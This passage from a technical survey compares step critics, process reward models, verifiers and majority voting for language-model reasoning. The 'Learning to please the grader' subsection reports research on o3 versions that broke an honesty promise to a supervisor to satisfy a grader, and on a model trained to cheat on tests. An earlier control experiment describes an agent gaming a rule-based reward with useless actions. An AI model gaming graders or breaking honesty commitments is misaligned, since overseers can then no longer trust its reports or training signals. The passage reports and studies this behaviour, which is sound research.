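Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, used a critic that they had not trained for the task. Their method, DM-PRM, gives a log of an agent's attempt to a decision model, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For each action, it asks whether the step made progress towards completing the task. The advantage of step k becomes

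Aₖ + w(pₖ − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where Aₖ is the usual advantage and pₖ is the decision model's answer. The average and standard deviation of the answers in the group are μ and σ, and w sets the weight. If pₖ is 0.9, μ is 0.4 and σ is 0.25, the action gets an extra credit of 2w.

Unlike VeriGate, DM-PRM adds this credit in every group. The credit matters most early in training, when all attempts in a group often fail. In the first round, all attempts failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

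The table shows success rates after training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. GiGPO and GraphGPO are versions of GRPO that also compare actions taken from the same situation in different attempts.

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
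| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gains over plain GRPO are large, and scoring took less than 2% of the training time. The gains are smaller when the training method already assigns some credit to individual actions.

A control experiment shows how much the source of the scores matters. Fan, Zheng and colleagues replaced the decision model with a rule that gave a score of 1 to any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one. After 60 rounds, the agent trained with this rule succeeded in 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% for DM-PRM. This agent had learned to look around and check what it was carrying, which satisfied the rule but did not advance the task. Each figure comes from one training run, but the differences are large.

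Good scores can also train the agent badly if the algorithm compares the wrong actions. An untrained WebShop agent often bought the wrong product, so purchases scored low and searches scored high. When the algorithm compared every action with a single average, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. The researchers corrected this by comparing purchases with other purchases and searches with other searches.

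The decision model's input also included whether each attempt had succeeded. This is reasonable during training, but a critic that scores steps while an agent is still working would not have that information. The experiments covered one small model in two simulated environments and scored actions rather than steps in a written argument.

### Learning to please the grader

Besides exploiting the flaws of one critic, a model might learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing it. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, the model behaves just like one that follows their intentions.

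Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

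In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences about programming style more closely, although this trend was stronger in some tests than in others. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original.

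The study does not show that step critics cause this behaviour. But a step critic is also a grader, and it gives the reasoner many more scores to learn from. If the reasoner learned to write steps that the critic scores highly, those scores would no longer be good evidence that the steps were sound.

### Step rewards and human oversight

Step rewards can help people oversee a model because they let trainers reward an approved way of reasoning as well as a right answer. *Beyond Outcome Verification* applies this to judging the risk of bias in medical studies. Published guidelines set out how a reviewer should reach a verdict, and a program checks each of the model's steps against them. The resulting models followed the guidelines closely, and their final verdicts were more consistent with their steps. Their F1 scores were up to 6.5% higher than those of models rewarded only for the final verdict.

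The drawback is that training on the written reasoning may make it a poorer guide to what the model is actually doing.

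## Whether a separate critic adds anything for its cost

Every use of a critic takes computation that a developer could instead spend on more attempts at the problem, followed by a majority vote. The case for a step critic rests on four premises:

1. A wrong answer usually comes from a wrong step that can be located.
2. A critic finds that step more reliably than the reasoner avoids it.
3. Knowing where the step is makes a repair possible.
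4. The repair improves accuracy more than further attempts at the same cost.

The case needs all four, and they hold to different degrees.

### Whether there is a wrong step to find

The pens problem fits the first premise well, since Step 3 is false and correcting it gives $9. Other failures contain no false step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a search that kept the partial solutions with the highest step scores. The problem asked how many numbers of a certain kind could all be prime, and solving it required an argument about divisibility. The search instead produced a solution that calculated the terms of a sequence one by one, up to the 21st. Every step was true but made no progress toward the answer, and each scored 0.999 or 1.000.

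Harder questions also produce errors of omission. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite answers to science and mathematics questions as chains of small, justified steps. Other models then judged each step. Of the 4,547 issues they raised, 44.4% were hidden premises, or unstated assumptions that the argument needed. Another 24.6% were misapplied theorems, and only 11.2% were arithmetic errors like Step 3. No person confirmed these labels. A critic can still trace a hidden premise to the step that relies on it, but it has to notice that the premise is missing from the text.

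Solutions with right answers can also contain wrong steps. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports a manual review of 90 such solutions in which a critic had flagged a step. In 44.4% of them, the flagged step contained an error. One solution contained the false claim that two circles did not meet at the origin, but still reached the correct slope for the line through their intersections. Correcting that step would have made the reasoning sounder without changing the answer.

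### When checking is easier than producing

A finished Sudoku grid is easy to check, but filling it in can take a long search. To check it, a program confirms that each row, column and box contains every digit once and that the original digits are still in place. Formal proofs are similar, because finding one may take a new idea, while a proof assistant such as Lean checks each line against fixed rules. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks proof assistants as the strongest source of verification, ahead of executable tests, and puts a model's own opinion near the bottom.

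Most steps in ordinary reasoning have no such test. To check "25% of 12 is 4", a critic has to work out a percentage, which is the task the reasoner just got wrong. The critic may still have an advantage, because it can concentrate on one small question or use another method. For instance, it can multiply 4 by 4 to get 16, which shows that 4 is not a quarter of 12. Judging whether a plan suits a problem is harder, and may take as much insight as solving the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that there is no easy objective check for open-ended writing or ambiguous advice.

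Outside feedback helps only with errors that trigger it. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) tested whether models could recover from mistakes in using software tools. They did better when the tool returned an explicit error, for example because of an invalid input, than when they chose the wrong tool but gave it valid inputs, which produced no error. Formal checks have a similar gap. Lean would accept a valid proof about packs of four pens even if the original problem had packs of a different size. Gupta and colleagues point out that someone must therefore also confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

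### Errors that the reasoner and critic share

A critic built from the reasoner may share its misconceptions. Suppose the critic checks each step by redoing it, and catches 90% of random slips but no errors caused by shared misconceptions. If half of the reasoner's errors are random slips and half come from shared misconceptions, the critic catches 45% of all errors. Repeating the check could raise this to 50% at most.

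Early tests of self-correction were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

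Earlier studies, including *Reflexion*, reported gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains depended on using the answer key to decide when to stop, which kept the model from changing right answers. GPT-4 reached 97.5% with the key. The GPT-4 tests used only 200 questions per subject, and the models predate those trained to reason at length.

More recent results are mixed. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, four of six models judged their own traces less accurately than other models' traces, while the other two judged their own more accurately. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to mark it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Its developers added the self-assessment rewards to counter this.

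Some evidence also suggests that self-evaluation can work. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute*, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote eight solutions to each problem and chose among them by judging both the steps and each solution as a whole. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% with one solution to between 66.7% and 73.3%, depending on which part of the output it judged. A separate 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 56.7% when choosing from 64 solutions by the same reasoning model. But the test is small, and the paper does not compare these results with majority voting.

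Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, tested more directly whether it matters which model acts as the critic. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters wrote four solutions to each problem. When the answers differed, a checker read one solution for each answer and judged which were sound. The checker was the solver itself in one condition and gpt-oss-120b in another, with the same instructions and solutions.

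These instructions required the checker to quote the facts each solution relied on, test the conditions its method required and identify the first flawed step. In a third condition, gpt-oss-120b reasoned freely and picked an answer. JEEBench contains questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Test | Majority vote | Solver checks itself | Stronger model, itemised | Stronger model, free-form | Perfect choice |
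|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.5% | 85.1% | 93.5% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| MATH-500 | 56.4% | 54.1% | 62.3% | 66.0% | 68.8% |
| JEEBench | 24.0% | 21.8% | 27.5% | 36.7% | 41.8% |

Self-checking lowered accuracy on all three tests, although the drop on JEEBench could be due to chance. The stronger model raised accuracy every time. Half of the problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped to approve, which could have favoured that model. However, it also beat voting on the original problems.

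The self-checks often included the crucial fact but misapplied it. In one problem, the pay was $4 per lawn only after the first four lawns. The solver quoted this rule word for word, then approved a solution that counted $4 for every lawn.

### How much evidence a critic has to provide

Agrawal and colleagues also worked out when a critic should overrule a vote. The strength of its approval is the likelihood ratio,

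Λ = P(approves | answer is right) / P(approves | answer is wrong)

On GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time (odds of about 3.5), and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time (odds of about 0.107). The critic's approval would have to multiply the one-vote answer's odds by more than 32 to make it the better choice. In a two-two tie, any factor above 1 is enough.

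The solver's approval of its own answers had a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which would raise the single-vote answer's chance of being right from 9.7% to about 15%. The stronger checker's ratio was 47.5, which would raise it to about 84%. The second premise is therefore slightly wrong, because a critic can make more mistakes than the reasoner and still help if its verdicts are informative enough for the decision they affect.

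It is less clear why the stronger model did better, since it differed from the solvers in size, model family and training. It may have solved the problems itself and picked the matching answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of reasoning about video, recommends testing for this by giving the verifier the question without the candidate answers. If the verifier does equally well, it could replace the reasoner. Agrawal and colleagues did not run this test.

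### How false alarms add up

A step critic has many chances to be wrong about a good solution. If it accepts 95% of correct steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts all 20 steps of a correct trace is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A critic would have to accept about 99.5% of correct steps to accept 90% of correct 20-step traces. Xu and colleagues' self-critic accepted 85.1% of correct steps, and at that rate would accept only 4% of those traces.

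False alarms are unlikely to be fully independent. A critic that tends to misjudge a certain notation may raise several false alarms in one trace and none in the next, so more traces would pass than this calculation suggests. If false alarms always occurred together, 95% of traces would pass.

Suppose that half of all 20-step traces contain one wrong step, and the critic catches 60% of wrong steps and accepts 95% of correct ones. If its errors are independent, it flags at least one step in 85% of the faulty traces and in 64% of the correct ones. A flag is therefore weak evidence that a trace is faulty, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Only about 24% of the flagged steps are wrong.

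Whether this critic is useful depends on how its flags are used. Discarding every flagged trace would lose nearly two thirds of the correct ones. But in the pens example, redoing a step was worthwhile once the chance of an error passed about 13%, and 24% is well above that. Critics that raise many false alarms are better suited to triggering repairs that take little compute than to rejecting whole solutions.

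Strict checks can reject many correct solutions. The itemised check by gpt-oss-120b approved 86.7% of correct solutions on GSM8K, 60.8% on MATH-500 and 25.0% on JEEBench. These rejections explain why it did worse than the free-form check, but Agrawal and colleagues could not establish why its approval rate fell so far.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar drawback on problems that the reasoner could already solve. On part of MATH-500, 96.7% of its first answers were right. Step checks raised accuracy to 98.5% on the attempts that produced an answer, but 13.3% of attempts produced none. On harder GPQA science questions, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 87.6% when the system answered, but it answered only 35% of the time. Software failures ended 37% of the GPQA attempts, so not all of the missing answers were false alarms.

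One remedy is to check the alleged errors too. The system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes possible errors in a solution, then judges each one several times separately. On a set of problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, it rejected 86.2% of wrong solutions while rejecting no more than 5% of correct ones. Repeatedly judging the whole solution caught 41.4% of wrong solutions under the same limit. Training the model that checks the alleged errors raised the system's rejection rate for wrong solutions from 86.2% to 94.8%. All three methods used about 128,000 tokens per solution, enough for many new attempts at most problems.

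### What the same computation could buy

The third premise, that locating an error allows a repair, has some support. Redoing rejected steps helped in Kwon and colleagues' experiments, whereas changing attention heads gave mostly small gains. A repair also has to help more than additional attempts using the same amount of computation would.

A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, whether it reads the token or writes it. A PRM of the reasoner's size that reads every solution once therefore about doubles the arithmetic. A fair rival to best-of-N with this critic is majority voting over about 2N solutions. More generally, scoring each solution multiplies its cost by

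1 + critic's parameters / reasoner's parameters

The delay is smaller than this suggests, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time.

Generative verifiers cost more because they write out their checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give the cost of S solutions with V checks each as

C = S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution, and the same model writes both. With λ = 2 and V = 32, each solution costs 65 times as much as an unchecked one, so checking four solutions costs as much as voting over 260.

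Singhi and colleagues compared a verifier with majority voting, using Llama-3.1-8B on 128 problems from MATH. Including the checks, the verifier needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy. It needed only a quarter as many solutions, but it checked each one 32 times. Beating the best result from voting by 3.8% took 128 times as much computation.

Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so the verifier helped mainly beyond that point. It also helped more on hard problems, where its relative gain reached 30%. A good critic can choose a right answer that appears only once among many wrong ones, which voting cannot do.

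Huang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about debates between copies of GPT-3.5. A debate that used nine responses scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 88.2% for a vote over nine independent responses. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with a separately trained critic that commented on each step. The critic raised the highest achievable accuracy even when compared with voting over two and three times as many samples.

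Gupta and colleagues made the closest comparison for step checks. Their system wrote about 45,000 tokens per problem, as many as eight or nine ordinary solutions. They compared it with a rule that answered only when eight solutions all agreed. Both methods answered 35% of the GPQA questions, and 87.6% of the answers from the step-checking system were correct, compared with 82.9% for unanimous voting. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so it is unclear from this study which method is better.

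### Guiding the reasoning with two scores

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* combines a critic with voting. Before adding a step to the trace, the program estimates the proposed step's correctness, c, and the value after it, v. It accepts the step with probability

w = (c × v)^α

where α sets how much the program trusts the critic. If the wrong Step 3 had c = 0.30 and v = 0.20, the program would accept it 6% of the time at α = 1. A correct step with 0.95 for both would pass 90% of the time. At α = 10, the wrong step would almost never pass, but the correct one would pass only 36% of the time. After five rejections, the program chooses one of the five proposals, favouring those with higher scores.

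The program builds five traces this way and takes a majority vote. Fadeeva and colleagues tested it on mathematics, science, common sense and logic, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reasoner and a 7-billion-parameter PRM as the critic. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks and the estimated computation per problem.

| Method | Accuracy | Trillion operations |
|---|---|---|
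| One solution | 47.9% | 2.1 |
| Voting, 5 solutions | 53.0% | 9.1 |
| Voting, 25 solutions | 56.2% | 44.6 |
| Voting weighted by step scores, 5 solutions | 54.5% | 52.0 |
| Voting weighted by step scores, 25 solutions | 59.4% | 253.1 |
| Search by correctness scores | 46.0% | 338.9 |
| Search by predicted success, then voting | 60.7% | 216.5 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, α = 10 | 63.1% | 290.2 |

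Weighting the votes by step scores helps when the number of solutions is the same, but not when the amount of computation is nearly the same. Five scored solutions reached 54.5%, while 25 unscored ones reached 56.2% with slightly less computation. The critic is several times larger than the reasoner, so scoring a solution takes far more computation than writing it.

The guided method has the highest accuracy, but it uses as much computation as voting over roughly 160 solutions, a setting the table does not include. Going from 5 to 25 solutions raised voting's accuracy by 3.2 points. If a further sixfold increase added about as much, voting would reach 59% or 60%, and the guided method would probably still lead by around three points. But the same computation could also produce about 30 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter reasoner, which might do better than either method.

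The search by correctness scores used about 160 times as much computation as generating a single solution. It improved accuracy on MATH, which resembles the critic's training data, from 70.6% to 77.4%, but reduced accuracy on science questions from 56.0% to 44.8%. In one science question, the reasoner had to say whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page that runs from "parrot" to "property". Most of the sampled solutions correctly answered yes, but the critic gave higher scores to solutions that answered no on the grounds that pink has nothing to do with parrots or property. The solutions that answered yes partly deserved their low scores, because their reasoning was poor.

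### When a critic earns its cost

A strong critic can help more than extra votes. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, the free-form check by gpt-oss-120b added 21% to 69% to the tokens used for four solutions. The model uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as the small solvers. The same computation would therefore have produced fewer than three more votes. The fourth vote added at most 1.4 points, so three more would be unlikely to match the check's gains of 5.6 to 12.7 points, although the researchers did not test this.

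Judging separate steps seems to add less than choosing a capable judge. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* tested three reasoners on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, where a single solution was right 38.2% of the time on average. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that judged both the steps and the whole solution raised this to 52.0% by choosing from eight solutions. The 72-billion-parameter process reward model reached 50.6% by choosing from 64, with similar total compute. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 51.1% when it judged only whole solutions and 50.3% when it judged only steps. Adding step judgements to the whole-solution judgement gained 0.9 points and took about ten more checks per solution. This paper also gives no results for voting.

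Developers can save computation by using the critic only when needed. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter verifier scores two solutions, and the reasoner writes more only if the verifier scores both as wrong. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoner, this method reached 77% on AIME 2025 using three quarters as many tokens as voting.

The comparison changes most for small built-in critics. A probe adds so little computation that it should be compared with voting over N solutions instead of 2N. Zhuang and colleagues' one-token check beat voting over the same solutions every time, though the tests were small. But probes have been poor at finding the step that makes a trace go wrong. They may therefore be worth the extra computation for choosing answers, even where they aren't for repairing steps.

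Voting has limits that more samples cannot remove. It returns the wrong answer when most samples contain the same error, and on JEEBench, 46.2% of the unanimous answers were wrong. It also needs answers that a program can match, so it does not work for proofs or essays. For such tasks, a critic only has to beat a single attempt, which is much easier than beating a vote. The table compares the main options.

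| Method | Input | Source of truth | Added cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in probe | Hidden states or KV cache | Final answers or rollouts | Very small | Locates errors poorly and works with only one reasoner |
| Written self-critique | The reasoner's own text | The reasoner's judgement, sometimes trained on final answers | Extra text for each check | Shares the reasoner's misconceptions |
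| Separate PRM | Text of each step | Labels from people, rollouts or other models | About one more solution if it is the reasoner's size | Weak on unfamiliar subjects and can reward true but useless steps |
| Generative verifier | Text of the solution | Another model's checks, step labels or final answers | Often several solutions' worth of text | False alarms, and high cost when it repeats its checks |
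| Outcome check | Final answer, program or formal proof | Answer key, tests or rules of logic | Usually small | Needs a suitable check, and an answer key can pass bad reasoning |
| Majority voting | Final answers | Agreement between samples | None beyond the samples | Fails when most samples share an error |
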